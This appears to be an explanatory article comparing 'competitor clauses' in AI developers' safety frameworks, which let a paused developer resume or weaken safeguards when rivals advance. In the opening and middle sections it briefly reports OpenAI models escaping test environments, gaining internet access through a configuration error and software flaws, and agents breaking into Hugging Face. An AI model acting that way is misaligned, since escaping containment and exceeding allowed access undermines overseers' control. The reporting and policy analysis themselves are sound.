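# Clauses that let a paused AI developer resume when competitors advance

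## What a competitor clause is and why pauses have one

Some companies that build the most advanced AI models have publicly promised to stop training or releasing a model when they cannot yet make it safe enough. A few of these promises include a competitor clause, which lets the company resume, or continue with weaker protections than it first required of itself, if a rival moves ahead.

OpenAI came close to the situation these clauses are for in September 2026, when it halted training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times recounted the episode in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from later that autumn, OpenAI called the halt "a real competitive cost" and complained that it makes such decisions without knowing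 whether other laboratories keep to comparable standards. If a rival had released a dangerous model with hardly any protections during the halt, OpenAI could have turned to a clause it published in April 2025. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it reserved the right to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it first confirmed the change in risk and announced the adjustment. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October without using the clause, giving repairs and testing as its grounds.

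### What a developer promises when it promises to pause

A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing models under stated conditions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one on 19 September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* states that the company would pause scaling, meaning building more capable models, or delay releases whenever it could scale faster than it could follow the safety procedures for the level it had reached. Such documents are now called frontier safety frameworks. Eleven more companies have since adopted one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Not every framework contains a firm promise to pause.

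The main parts of a framework are capability thresholds and safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Safeguards are security against theft, restrictions on use, and measures to keep the model behaving as its developers intend.

In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, imagined a model that could walk a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. Its developer would have to stop users from getting that help and thieves from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who holds them run it. If the developer could not prevent misuse, it would have to keep the model out of use, even by its own staff. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as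 well as it could and build no more models with that ability until its security improved. For abilities that could lead to human extinction, METR thought a policy might commit a developer to an indefinite pause, because the necessary protections could depend on scientific advances that nobody can schedule.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. By then, OpenAI had stopped part of its training for two weeks.

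### The collective action problem

If two developers are each about to build a model that neither knows how to control, both would be safer if both waited. But if only one waits, it loses customers, staff and perhaps its place at the frontier, and the other developer still builds the dangerous model. Both can foresee this, so each has a reason to continue even if it would much prefer that both stop. This is a collective action problem because neither developer can bring about the outcome they both prefer by acting alone.

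Anthropic relied on this reasoning when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund, the company argued that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. It also argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

The two-developer story assumes that the rival would also pause if it could be sure the other developer would. A rival that mainly wants the lead would welcome someone else's pause and would continue regardless of any assurance. A paused company may struggle to tell which kind of rival it has, particularly when, as OpenAI complained, nobody knows much about the standards in other laboratories.

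When rivals also create risk, a developer's risk can be measured in two ways. Absolute risk is the risk from the developer's own systems, whatever others do. Marginal risk is the risk it adds to what others have already created. Suppose a rival's unprotected model, already on the market, enables nine criminal groups to make a dangerous pathogen. If a second developer releases an unprotected model that would by itself enable those nine groups and one more, its absolute risk is ten groups and its marginal risk is one.

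A competitor clause can change which of these numbers matters. Before the trigger, the developer has to show that its own model is safe. Afterwards, it may only have to show that its model adds little to the existing risk. OpenAI's clause sets roughly this test, requiring the company to find that its adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

### METR's advice of 2023

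METR gave the reasoning for an exit in its introduction to responsible scaling policies, dated 26 September 2023. Anthropic's policy, dated a week earlier, already had a narrow emergency exit, but METR was addressing developers in general. It wanted them to adopt policies under which they would pause, and it saw that if careful developers slowed down while careless ones rushed forward, the policies might fail to reduce risk or even increase it. So it advised developers to write some flexibility into their policies.

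The permission applied only if a developer believed that the risks from other actors' continued scaling were unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. Then, "in some scenarios", it might continue scaling while still working with governments on immediate limits that would bind all developers, including itself. It would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. METR wanted the company to describe this as a present danger, caused partly by its own systems, and to be accountable for going ahead. The company would keep testing for dangerous abilities throughout.

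That last disclosure is an unusual one to ask of a business, because a company that uses METR's exit has to announce that its own product is part of a catastrophic risk. Having to say so could deter companies from using the exit casually, and governments could take the announcement as a warning that voluntary restraint had failed. METR did not expect such restraint to be enough. It described these policies as a first step and no substitute for regulation, and it strengthened that point a month later after readers objected.

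METR did not say how to tell when a developer has exhausted its alternatives, so either a year of lobbying or a few letters might qualify. It also did not explain in that passage how one more developer scaling unsafely would make anyone safer, so companies have had to make that argument themselves.

### The parts of a clause

Competitor clauses differ a good deal, and most of the differences lie in seven places. The table sets them beside METR's template.

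| Part | What it settles | METR's 2023 advice |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Which developer, or group of developers, has to pause and may use the exit | A single developer with a responsible scaling policy |
| Trigger | The event or finding that allows use of the clause | Unacceptably high risks from others' continued scaling, with other avenues exhausted |
| Standard of evidence | How sure the developer must be that the trigger has occurred | The developer's own belief |
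| Who decides | The person or body that declares the trigger met | Not specified |
| What is released | Full resumption, or work under lower safeguards | Continued scaling, with testing still required |
| Duties on invoking | What the developer must do or disclose | Admit that its scaling is unsafe; keep working for limits on everyone |
| Return of the pause | Whether the old restraint comes back, and when | Not specified |

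A developer invokes a clause by declaring that its trigger has been met and acting on it. OpenAI's clause depends on a rival releasing a system, which outsiders can see, while METR's depends on continued scaling, much of which happens out of public view. A trigger tied to release is easier to verify but slower, since a rival may have used a model internally for months before selling it. A trigger tied to hidden progress responds sooner but is more prone to false alarms, meaning findings that a competitor has met the trigger when it has not. Both clauses also require the rival to be dangerous or poorly protected, so a lost lead is not enough by itself. A looser clause could drop that requirement and let the developer resume as soon as a competitor took the lead.

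Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group makes recommendations on safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The people with the final say are therefore also accountable for the company's commercial position. This doesn't necessarily make their judgement wrong, but a vague standard of evidence gives them a lot of discretion.

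A competitor clause can relax a single requirement or lift the whole pause. Allowing a developer to restart training with its security rules intact carries different risks from allowing it to drop a release restriction. Drafters can easily forget to specify when the pause should come back into force. A rival may withdraw its model or add the missing protections a month later, and unless the clause provides for that, a short-lived event can end the pause permanently.

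A matched commitment is a similar arrangement in which a developer's promise of restraint takes effect only if named others also restrain themselves. The developer is free until they do, whereas a developer with a competitor clause pauses first and may resume later. If every rival is careless, both developers end up unrestrained. The arrangements differ while nobody is sure whether rivals are restraining themselves, because the developer with the competitor clause is still paused and has to justify any change.

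### Other ways a pause ends

Most pauses so far have ended, or were meant to end, without any reference to a competitor. Usually the developer resumes once it has shown that its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's September pause ended this way after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of their closed test environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network and restarted. In August, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, it had held back its largest planned training run until it had more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as intended. By November the company described such pauses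 as routine. It wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model needs a safety review before each new stage, and that the company pauses training when it needs more time to meet its standards.

A government could also impose a pause that ends when a safety condition is met. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing and responsible scaling, gives qualified support to an American moratorium on very large training runs that would last until there was a convincing, scientifically grounded way to bound the risks. A foreign rival's progress would not end such a moratorium.

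Some pauses end after a fixed time. In 2026, Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it said was unrelated to any safety incident, as the Greek outlet InfoCom noted in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Ending such a pause requires no finding about safety or rivals. The pause may end too early or too late for the danger at hand, but nobody has to argue about whether it is over.

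The developer can also amend the promise. Anthropic did so on 24 February 2026, when the third version of its policy dropped the commitment to pause. The company was not in a pause at the time. Williams and Freund compare this with two alternatives, in which Anthropic would have kept the commitment and either paused when required or used its existing exit. They prefer the open amendment, partly because a company that relies on its exit has an incentive to argue that the company is adding little risk even when it is adding a lot. OpenAI also appears to be planning a revision, judging by Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), published after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

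Amendment is the hardest of these endings to distinguish from a competitor clause, because the motive can be identical. A clause sets the grounds for resuming and the company's duties in advance, while a company that amends its own policy can choose new ones. A clause with heavy duties may therefore go unused if amending the policy is easier than invoking the clause. Competition can also influence a company's finding that its safeguards are adequate. A company worried about a rival has a motive to interpret its test results generously so that it can resume, and it never has to mention the rival.

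Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's competitor clause the day after OpenAI published it. Supporters of such clauses reply that no developer will promise to pause indefinitely while others overtake it, or keep that promise if it makes one, so a pause is believable only if the developer has a way to end it. Opponents expect some rival to be advancing at almost any moment in a race, so the clause would nearly always allow the developer to resume, and competitive pressure would soon end the pause. Others want developers to agree jointly on restraint and to resume only in response to a narrow set of verified breaches.

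## The clauses in company policies, compared

Anthropic has written three competitor clauses since 2023, and OpenAI has written one. Anthropic's earliest clause applied only if a rival was so reckless that it threatened the world with imminent catastrophe. Under the 2026 wording, one of Anthropic's duties to delay can end if a rival simply catches up, even if that rival is careful. The condition in OpenAI's April 2025 clause falls between these two, and that clause requires the most proof before the developer may act.

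### Anthropic's emergency exit of 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling AI so recklessly that it would probably soon cause a global catastrophe unless stopped. AI also had to be useful in stopping that actor. Anthropic would consult governments before acting and explain the compromise publicly.

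Hardly any commercial rival could have triggered this clause. A company that overtook Anthropic with a badly protected model would not be a rogue state, and the harm from its model might be serious without being imminent or global. The clause was also defensive. Anthropic would relax its rules because its own AI could help against the bad actor, so it needed some reason to think that going ahead would reduce the danger. Later clauses let a developer go ahead on the weaker ground that it adds little to a danger others have already created.

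Anthropic did not say who would declare the emergency or how the restrictions would come back afterwards. These omissions mattered less because the clause was so unlikely to be used.

### The footnote of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic broadened its clause in the second version of its policy, which took effect in October 2024. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the clause is a footnote to the rule on amending the policy. It applies when a rival has passed a capability threshold, or is "on track to imminently pass" one, without protections equivalent to Anthropic's, and the rival's actions therefore pose a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its contribution to the risk would be small.

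Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. METR had recommended something similar, but it wanted a developer to exhaust its advocacy before going ahead, whereas Anthropic could start its advocacy afterwards.

Anthropic assumed that it would add little risk and did not promise to measure how much. That assumption can be wrong. For example, if a rival's poorly protected model has a few thousand users and Anthropic then relaxes the protections on a similar model with many millions, Anthropic's model could reach far more would-be attackers. Anthropic could also have acted on a forecast, because a rival only had to be on track to pass a threshold, and Anthropic did not promise any particular check on such forecasts.

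The footnote could have allowed a pause to end, although it mentions only lower safeguards. Version 2.2 grouped protections into numbered standards and required ASL-3 for models past certain thresholds. If one of Anthropic's models required ASL-3 security that the company didn't yet have, the company would not train another model as capable. It would monitor new models during training and pause any that reached the same "effective compute" as the existing model, a measure that combines raw computation with improvements in algorithms. Training could restart once the security standard was in place and Anthropic had established that it was sufficient. Anthropic could therefore have met these conditions by lowering the standard instead of improving its security. Lowering the separate deployment standard would not have ended a pause, because training depended only on the security standard.

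The footnote is part of the rule on amendments, so a decision to use it would presumably have followed that rule. Under the rule, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that helps oversee the company, and Anthropic publishes the new text before it takes effect. The footnote set no minimum level for the safeguards and no date for restoring them.

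### OpenAI's four conditions

The "Marginal risk" section of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another frontier developer has a system with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. OpenAI must also find that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise overall risk, announce it, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that comparison.

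OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that releases a high-risk system, but the framework itself also covers a rival that develops one without releasing it. OpenAI could therefore invoke the clause in response to a model that no outsider has seen, though it would struggle to confirm the facts rigorously.

OpenAI's duty to stay more protective than its rival sets a minimum that Anthropic's footnote lacked, but that minimum depends on how protective the rival is. If protection were scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and the rival at 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 as long as it judged that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. If the rival later dropped to 1, OpenAI could go lower still, subject only to the same judgement about overall risk.

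OpenAI can lower its requirements only in the capability area where the rival created the danger. For example, a rival's AI that helps with biological weapons would not allow OpenAI to relax its cybersecurity rules.

The clause's effect depends on the model's capability level. At High capability, OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before deployment, so lowering the requirement could bring forward a release but would not affect training. At Critical capability, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, so lowering the requirement could allow a paused training run to restart. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, Astra is the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Before Astra, the clause had no obvious use in ending a training pause.

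Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't invoke the clause. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of how other developers protect models past the same thresholds. If several dangerous models are already on sale, the group might accept safeguards that it would once have rejected. OpenAI would not have adjusted any requirement, so it might not have to meet the four conditions or tell the public that a rival had affected the decision.

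OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's and the European Union's rules on frontier models, could limit the clause. It has no competitor clause of its own, and under it OpenAI does not deploy a model while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI applies it alongside the framework that contains the clause, so lowering a requirement in one would not automatically satisfy the other. The limit depends largely on what risk OpenAI considers acceptable, and the sources for its risk assessments include market analyses and insights from other deployed models.

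### Anthropic's commitments of 2026

Anthropic's earlier policies required it to pause but made an exception for dangerous rivals. Since February 2026, it has had to delay only in situations defined partly by its competitors' position. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it declined to follow unilaterally. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, describes three scenarios, two of which can require a delay.

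Both apply only to "highly capable" models, and few models will qualify. Anthropic would count a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five). The label also applies if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is automating AI research. Anthropic looks for two years of ordinary progress in one year.

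Because progress compounds, doubling its rate means making two years' progress in one. If developers triple both their computation and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, the effective scale of training grows 9-fold in one year and 81-fold in two. At double that rate, it would grow 81-fold in one year, rather than 18-fold. Anthropic clarified in July that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles slow it by as much, leaving the overall rate of progress unchanged.

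Many dangerous models would fall short of this. A model that could stand in for a world-leading specialist in developing a new biological weapon crosses a different threshold in the policy. Anthropic plans to give such a model protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but crossing that threshold does not by itself trigger the delay commitments. Under version 2.2, by contrast, weapons thresholds could lead to a pause.

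#### When Anthropic is in the lead

The most demanding promise applies when Anthropic has, or will imminently develop, a highly capable model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

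Anthropic's duty to delay is harder to start than to end. It begins only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close to a comparable model, and such evidence may rarely exist because competitors keep much of their most advanced work private. The duty ends when Anthropic stops believing that its lead is significant, even without proof that a rival has caught up. An unconfirmed report about a rival's training run might be enough to end it.

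Suppose that clear evidence means at least 90 per cent confidence that rivals are far behind, and that believing in the lead means more than 50 per cent. At 70 per cent confidence, Anthropic would not have to begin a delay, but it would have to continue one it had begun at 95 per cent. It could stop if its confidence fell to 50 per cent. Some doubt about the lead would therefore not be enough to end an existing delay. A rule that favoured delay more strongly would require Anthropic to wait unless it had clear evidence that a rival was close, so it would have to begin waiting even at 70 per cent.

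Even the protection for an existing delay can be disputed. The scenario's description includes clear evidence, so Anthropic could claim that the whole commitment lapses once the evidence is no longer clear. The separate wording on when the delay ends counts against that reading.

Anthropic does not define a significant lead. Under this clause, the duty ends once that lead is gone, however careful the rival is. Anthropic's 2025 footnote and OpenAI's clause, by contrast, both apply only if the rival has inferior protections.

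#### When competitors are careful

Another duty applies when competitors are careful. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors who have highly capable models, or soon will, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, it must meet or exceed their overall level of risk reduction and delay its own highly capable models as needed until it can. This matched commitment depends heavily on the word "all". If four competitors publish convincing safety arguments and a fifth publishes nothing, Anthropic probably lacks strong evidence about all five and so doesn't have to delay.

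Suppose Anthropic begins a delay in March with clear evidence that every rival is a year behind, and in June another company announces a model that closes most of the gap. Anthropic's duty as leader then ends, even if its safety argument is unfinished. If every competitor at that level can show strong protections, Anthropic has to match them and may have to keep waiting. If one of them is careless or merely secretive, the appendix no longer requires any delay. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

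The remaining scenario, "General upleveling", covers safety improvements by a competitor. If a competitor adopts a protection significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to do so. It doesn't have to delay anything in the meantime. The commitment isn't limited to highly capable models.

Anthropic can still pause when none of this applies. Anthropic (2026) clarified this in April after readers of the February version raised the point, and added in July that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. But a company can end a purely voluntary pause for any reason, including a rival's progress, without invoking a clause.

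### Approval by the board and the Trust

Anthropic's 2026 policy makes it harder for management alone to justify a risky decision by pointing to rivals. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report that assesses the dangers of its models and whether their benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If marginal risk analysis "plays a major role in a decision to move forward", the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

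If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies even partly on marginal risk analysis, it has to add four things to the report:

- what it knows about competitors' capabilities and protections
- how the comparison affected its risk assessment
- the benefits, if any, of keeping its models or advancing the frontier
- what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation

It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is limited.

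Requiring the Trust's approval is a stronger check than the 2025 footnote, which only required the board to consult the Trust. But Anthropic does not specify who decides whether marginal risk played a major or minor role, and the company's own experts draft the report. The board and the Trust also vote on the report, which may come after the decision. The policy allows internal deployments between reports, which Anthropic reviews in the next report, so the board and the Trust could be voting on a report about a model already in use.

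If competitors catch up, management might avoid the vote by concluding that the company no longer has a significant lead, which ends the duty to delay. It could then justify continuing mainly by the benefits of the company's work, and marginal risk might play only a small part in that argument.

Outside reviewers provide a partial check. When a report covers highly capable models and its redactions hide information that matters for judging the overall risk, at least one external reviewer must assess a nearly unredacted version of each section. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers cannot block a decision, but they could expose a weak claim about how close a competitor is.

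### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind included a looser condition in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. It described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they benefit society much less if only some developers use them. It said its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other relevant organisations adopt similar ones. Google DeepMind specified no triggering event, no standard of evidence and no duty to announce that it was holding back from adopting them. Other developers' failure to adopt protections could be reason enough, without any finding that a rival had advanced.

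Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario if it could not mitigate the risk. The word "uniquely" makes this threshold depend partly on what other models can do. If a rival's model already gave attackers the same help, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable the scenario. The duty to stop might then never arise, and Meta would not have to invoke a separate clause about competitors.

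### Changes since August 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would develop its Preparedness Framework further to reflect more capable models and the environments they operate in, but did not mention the competitor clause. Two weeks later, OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 framework in its post on Astra. In that framework, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the text before any model reached Critical capability, so Astra seems to have reached that level before the update. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new Preparedness Framework among the posts from 7 October to 9 November, so the 2025 clause appears to have stayed in place until at least 9 November.

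According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic's roadmap of 19 October includes the goal of writing a policy framework on the speed of AI development, because rules against deploying dangerous models may need a companion rule on how quickly research proceeds. Under Anthropic's scaling policy, roadmap goals are public targets, not hard commitments.

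Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had added a pause on releases to its six-week training delay. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the company may extend the training delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January, and it will hold back some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse meet a higher standard. These conditions concern Anthropic's own safety work, not a competitor's position.

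Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day restriction after it trains a model that advances AI capability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve later ones, Business Today reported. The difference suggests that Anthropic will accept a much longer delay if its competitors have to wait too.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

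In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised instead to stop competing with a rival and start assisting it if the rival was a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The Charter defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI was worried that the last stages of development could become a race without time for safety. It planned to work out the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. OpenAI still linked to the Charter from its website in November 2026.

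The Charter concerns rivals that OpenAI trusts, so it is consistent with OpenAI's 2025 clause, which concerns rivals with worse safeguards. The Charter differs more from Anthropic's promise to hold back while Anthropic is the leader. If a careful competitor closed the gap with a company that had been holding back, a promise like the Charter's would require the company to stop competing and help the competitor. Under Anthropic's wording, the company would no longer have to hold back as leader, and it would have to wait for its safeguards to catch up only if every other competitor at the frontier was also careful.

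The Charter leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious. A company that wants to keep competing has a motive to decide that its rivals are not, and that judgment would also make a competitor clause easier to invoke.

### Which clauses can end a pause

Only Anthropic's promise as leader expressly provides for a delay to end. If Anthropic loses its lead, it no longer has to wait, and it does not have to meet a lower standard in place of the one it was working towards. Its general plans, including its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, remain in place, as does its duty to publish Risk Reports. Anthropic's 2025 footnote and OpenAI's clause instead let the developer lower the safeguard requirement that was holding it back. The developer may then resume because it meets the new requirement.

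The clauses also differ in whether a developer's commitments can apply again after they lapse. The promise Anthropic makes for when it is in the lead would apply again if a rival dropped out and Anthropic once more had clear evidence that no other developer was close. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's earlier ones don't provide for restoring the old safeguards if the rival improves its own or withdraws its model.

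| Part | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, 2025 text | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026, when in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A clearly bad actor threatens imminent global catastrophe | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Loss of a significant lead |
| Standard of evidence | Not specified | Not specified | Rigorous confirmation | Anthropic's own belief |
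| Who decides | Not specified, but Anthropic must consult governments | The board, in consultation with the Trust | Company leadership, with oversight by a board committee | Not specified; the board and Trust must approve the Risk Report if marginal risk plays a major role |
| What is released | The policy's restrictions in general | Required safeguards, which could end a training pause | Safeguards in one capability area, which could allow release or, at Critical level, further development | The duty to delay |
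| Limit on the release | Not specified | None | No meaningful rise in overall risk; safeguards stay above the rival's | None, unless all competitors are demonstrably careful |
| Duties on invoking | Explain the compromise to the public | Acknowledge overall risk; press the US government to act | Announce the change; share supporting information | Four added analyses in the Risk Report if marginal risk is part of the case and industry-wide risk is high |
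| Return of the pause | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Applies again if clear evidence of a lead returns |

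## The case for a clause: a promise that can be kept

A developer that promises to pause until its model is safe, whatever its rivals do, may be promising to give up most of its business. If a competitor overtakes it during the pause and takes its customers, the developer's directors will want to amend the policy, and they usually have the power to do so. Rivals can foresee this from the start, so they have little reason to hold back in return. Supporters of competitor clauses conclude that a developer should make a more limited promise that it can keep.

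Williams and Freund, who were sympathetic readers of Anthropic's pause commitment, already thought the company was unlikely to pause, which is partly why they worried less than others did when it dropped the commitment. Their forecast was never tested, because Anthropic rewrote the policy before its models reached the levels at which it expected the requirements to become very hard to meet alone.

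A more believable promise may also restrain the developer less. Suppose outsiders see a 20 per cent chance that a company will keep an unconditional promise to pause for 12 months, and a company that breaks its promise doesn't pause at all. They should expect 2.4 months of restraint on average. If adding a competitor clause raises their estimate of the chance that the company will keep its word to 80 per cent, they should expect more restraint only if the pause would last longer than three months before a rival triggered the clause. If a rival is always about to advance, the added credibility is worth little.

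METR thought that a developer with an exit clause would still give priority to its protections, because otherwise it would have to go ahead openly with dangerous AI. That incentive depends on the duty to disclose, since a company that could resume without admitting anything would have less to lose by neglecting its protections.

### Two developers deciding whether to pause

A simple game shows how a clause could make a developer more willing to pause. Two developers each decide whether to pause without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs in the table are illustrative and combine profit with safety. Both developers prefer a joint pause to any other outcome, because neither loses ground and nobody builds the dangerous model. A developer that resumes alone takes the lead but faces the danger from its own model. The other developer faces the same danger and falls behind.

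| Outcome for a developer | Payoff without clauses | Payoff if both have a fast clause |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 4 | 4 |
| It resumes while the other stays paused | 3 | 2.5 |
| It stays paused while the other resumes | 0 | 1.5 |
| Both resume | 2 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the other developer pauses. Without clauses, a developer can expect 4p from pausing and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from resuming, so pausing is better only if p is above 2/3. A developer that thinks the other has a 1/2 chance of pausing can expect 2 from pausing and 2.5 from resuming, so it resumes. If both reason this way, each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have got if both had paused.

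Now suppose each developer has a clause that lets it resume soon after the other does. The developer left behind recovers part of its position, which raises its payoff from 0 to 1.5. The developer that resumed first keeps its lead for less time, which cuts its payoff from 3 to 2.5. Pausing is now worth 1.5 + 2.5p and resuming 2 + 0.5p, so pausing is better whenever p is above 1/4. When p is 1/2, a developer can expect 2.75 from pausing and 2.25 from resuming, so both developers pause.

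Most of the improvement comes from protecting the developer left behind. Raising its payoff to 1.5 would by itself lower the necessary trust from 2/3 to 1/3, while cutting the reward for resuming alone would lower it only to 4/7. A developer can therefore benefit from a clause even if its rival doesn't have one, because it would need to be only 1/3 confident that the rival will pause. The rival would need to be 4/7 confident that the developer will pause, down from 2/3, because it knows that any lead it takes will not last.

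The clause has to work quickly to have this effect. If finding evidence and restarting takes so long that each payoff moves only a third as far, a developer has to be about 56 per cent sure that the other will pause before pausing itself. A demanding standard of evidence, like the rigorous confirmation in OpenAI's clause, therefore makes starting a pause riskier, although it also guards against false alarms.

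A rival that wants the lead above all else might value resuming alone at 4.5, more than the 4 it assigns to a joint pause. It would then resume whatever it expected the other developer to do. The other developer's clause could deter it only by reducing the value of a lead to below 4, so the half-point reduction in the table would not be enough. With a value of 3.5, the rival would pause if it were at least 80 per cent sure that the other developer would too. That threshold would fall to 50 per cent if the rival also had a clause that raised its own payoff from being left behind to 1.5.

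A clause also cannot start a pause between developers who are each convinced that the other will resume. Each would get 1.5 by pausing and 2 by resuming, so both would resume. In the game, a clause helps developers who are moderately confident that the other will pause, but not confident enough to pause without a clause.

### The cost of falling behind

The developer left behind does badly in the game, but supporters of an exit think the rest of the world would lose too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this has not yet happened, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

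A careless developer can pressure others to move faster by releasing a stronger model. Customers then compare every other product with it, and investors ask paused companies why they have nothing similar. A company that had planned three more months of testing may settle for one. If a careful developer stays near the frontier, customers can choose a safer product of similar quality. But they lose this benefit if the company keeps up by dropping the safeguards that made its product safer.

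There is some evidence that a leading developer can influence others. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one. Some companies also built filters against biological misuse that resemble Anthropic's, and governments in California, New York and the European Union began to require developers to publish frameworks. But Anthropic is judging its own influence, and the other companies might have acted anyway. Anthropic's policy also contained a promise to pause at the time, so the promise may have been part of what others copied.

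Law can strengthen this influence. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary set of rules that developers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories agree to keep their safety frameworks at or above the state of the art. A careful company that develops a better protection could therefore raise the standard its competitors have to meet. This would probably be harder if the company had fallen so far behind that its methods no longer suited the newest models.

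Anthropic's fear of losing its ability to do safety research is more plausible for a long pause than for a short one. A company that stops training new models can still study its existing ones for months. It would have more trouble studying abilities that only newer models have, such as new ways of deceiving their overseers. A six-week pause would hardly affect this research, but a two-year pause might leave the company working on obsolete systems.

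Restraint can produce safety research. Anthropic developed its filters for dangerous biological and chemical content to meet the ASL-3 standard in its own policy. When it activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, the policy already contained the broader competitor clause of 2024, so the clause had not removed the pressure to do the work. This was a fairly mild test, since Anthropic found it could introduce those safeguards alone and at reasonable cost.

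Many supporters also want careful companies to stay at the frontier so that governments will listen to them. A leading company can call for a general halt without seeming to do so because it is losing. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an essay from the debate over METR's proposal, treats voluntary action by companies as insufficient and presents regulation as the most realistic approach if the risk is large. It suggests that governments might limit how fast the computation used for frontier training grows.

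Holden Karnofsky, whom METR thanked for help with the framing of its 2023 advice, later led the development of Anthropic's 2026 policy. Williams and Freund report that he has said sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". They reply that if Anthropic believes only strong regulation can solve the collective action problem, it should push harder for it. They acknowledge the difficult politics, but say Anthropic's efforts seem weaker than its own reasoning implies they should be. A company that resumes to keep its influence has to use it, because otherwise the world takes on the risk without getting the benefit.

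### Rigid promises and uncertain evidence

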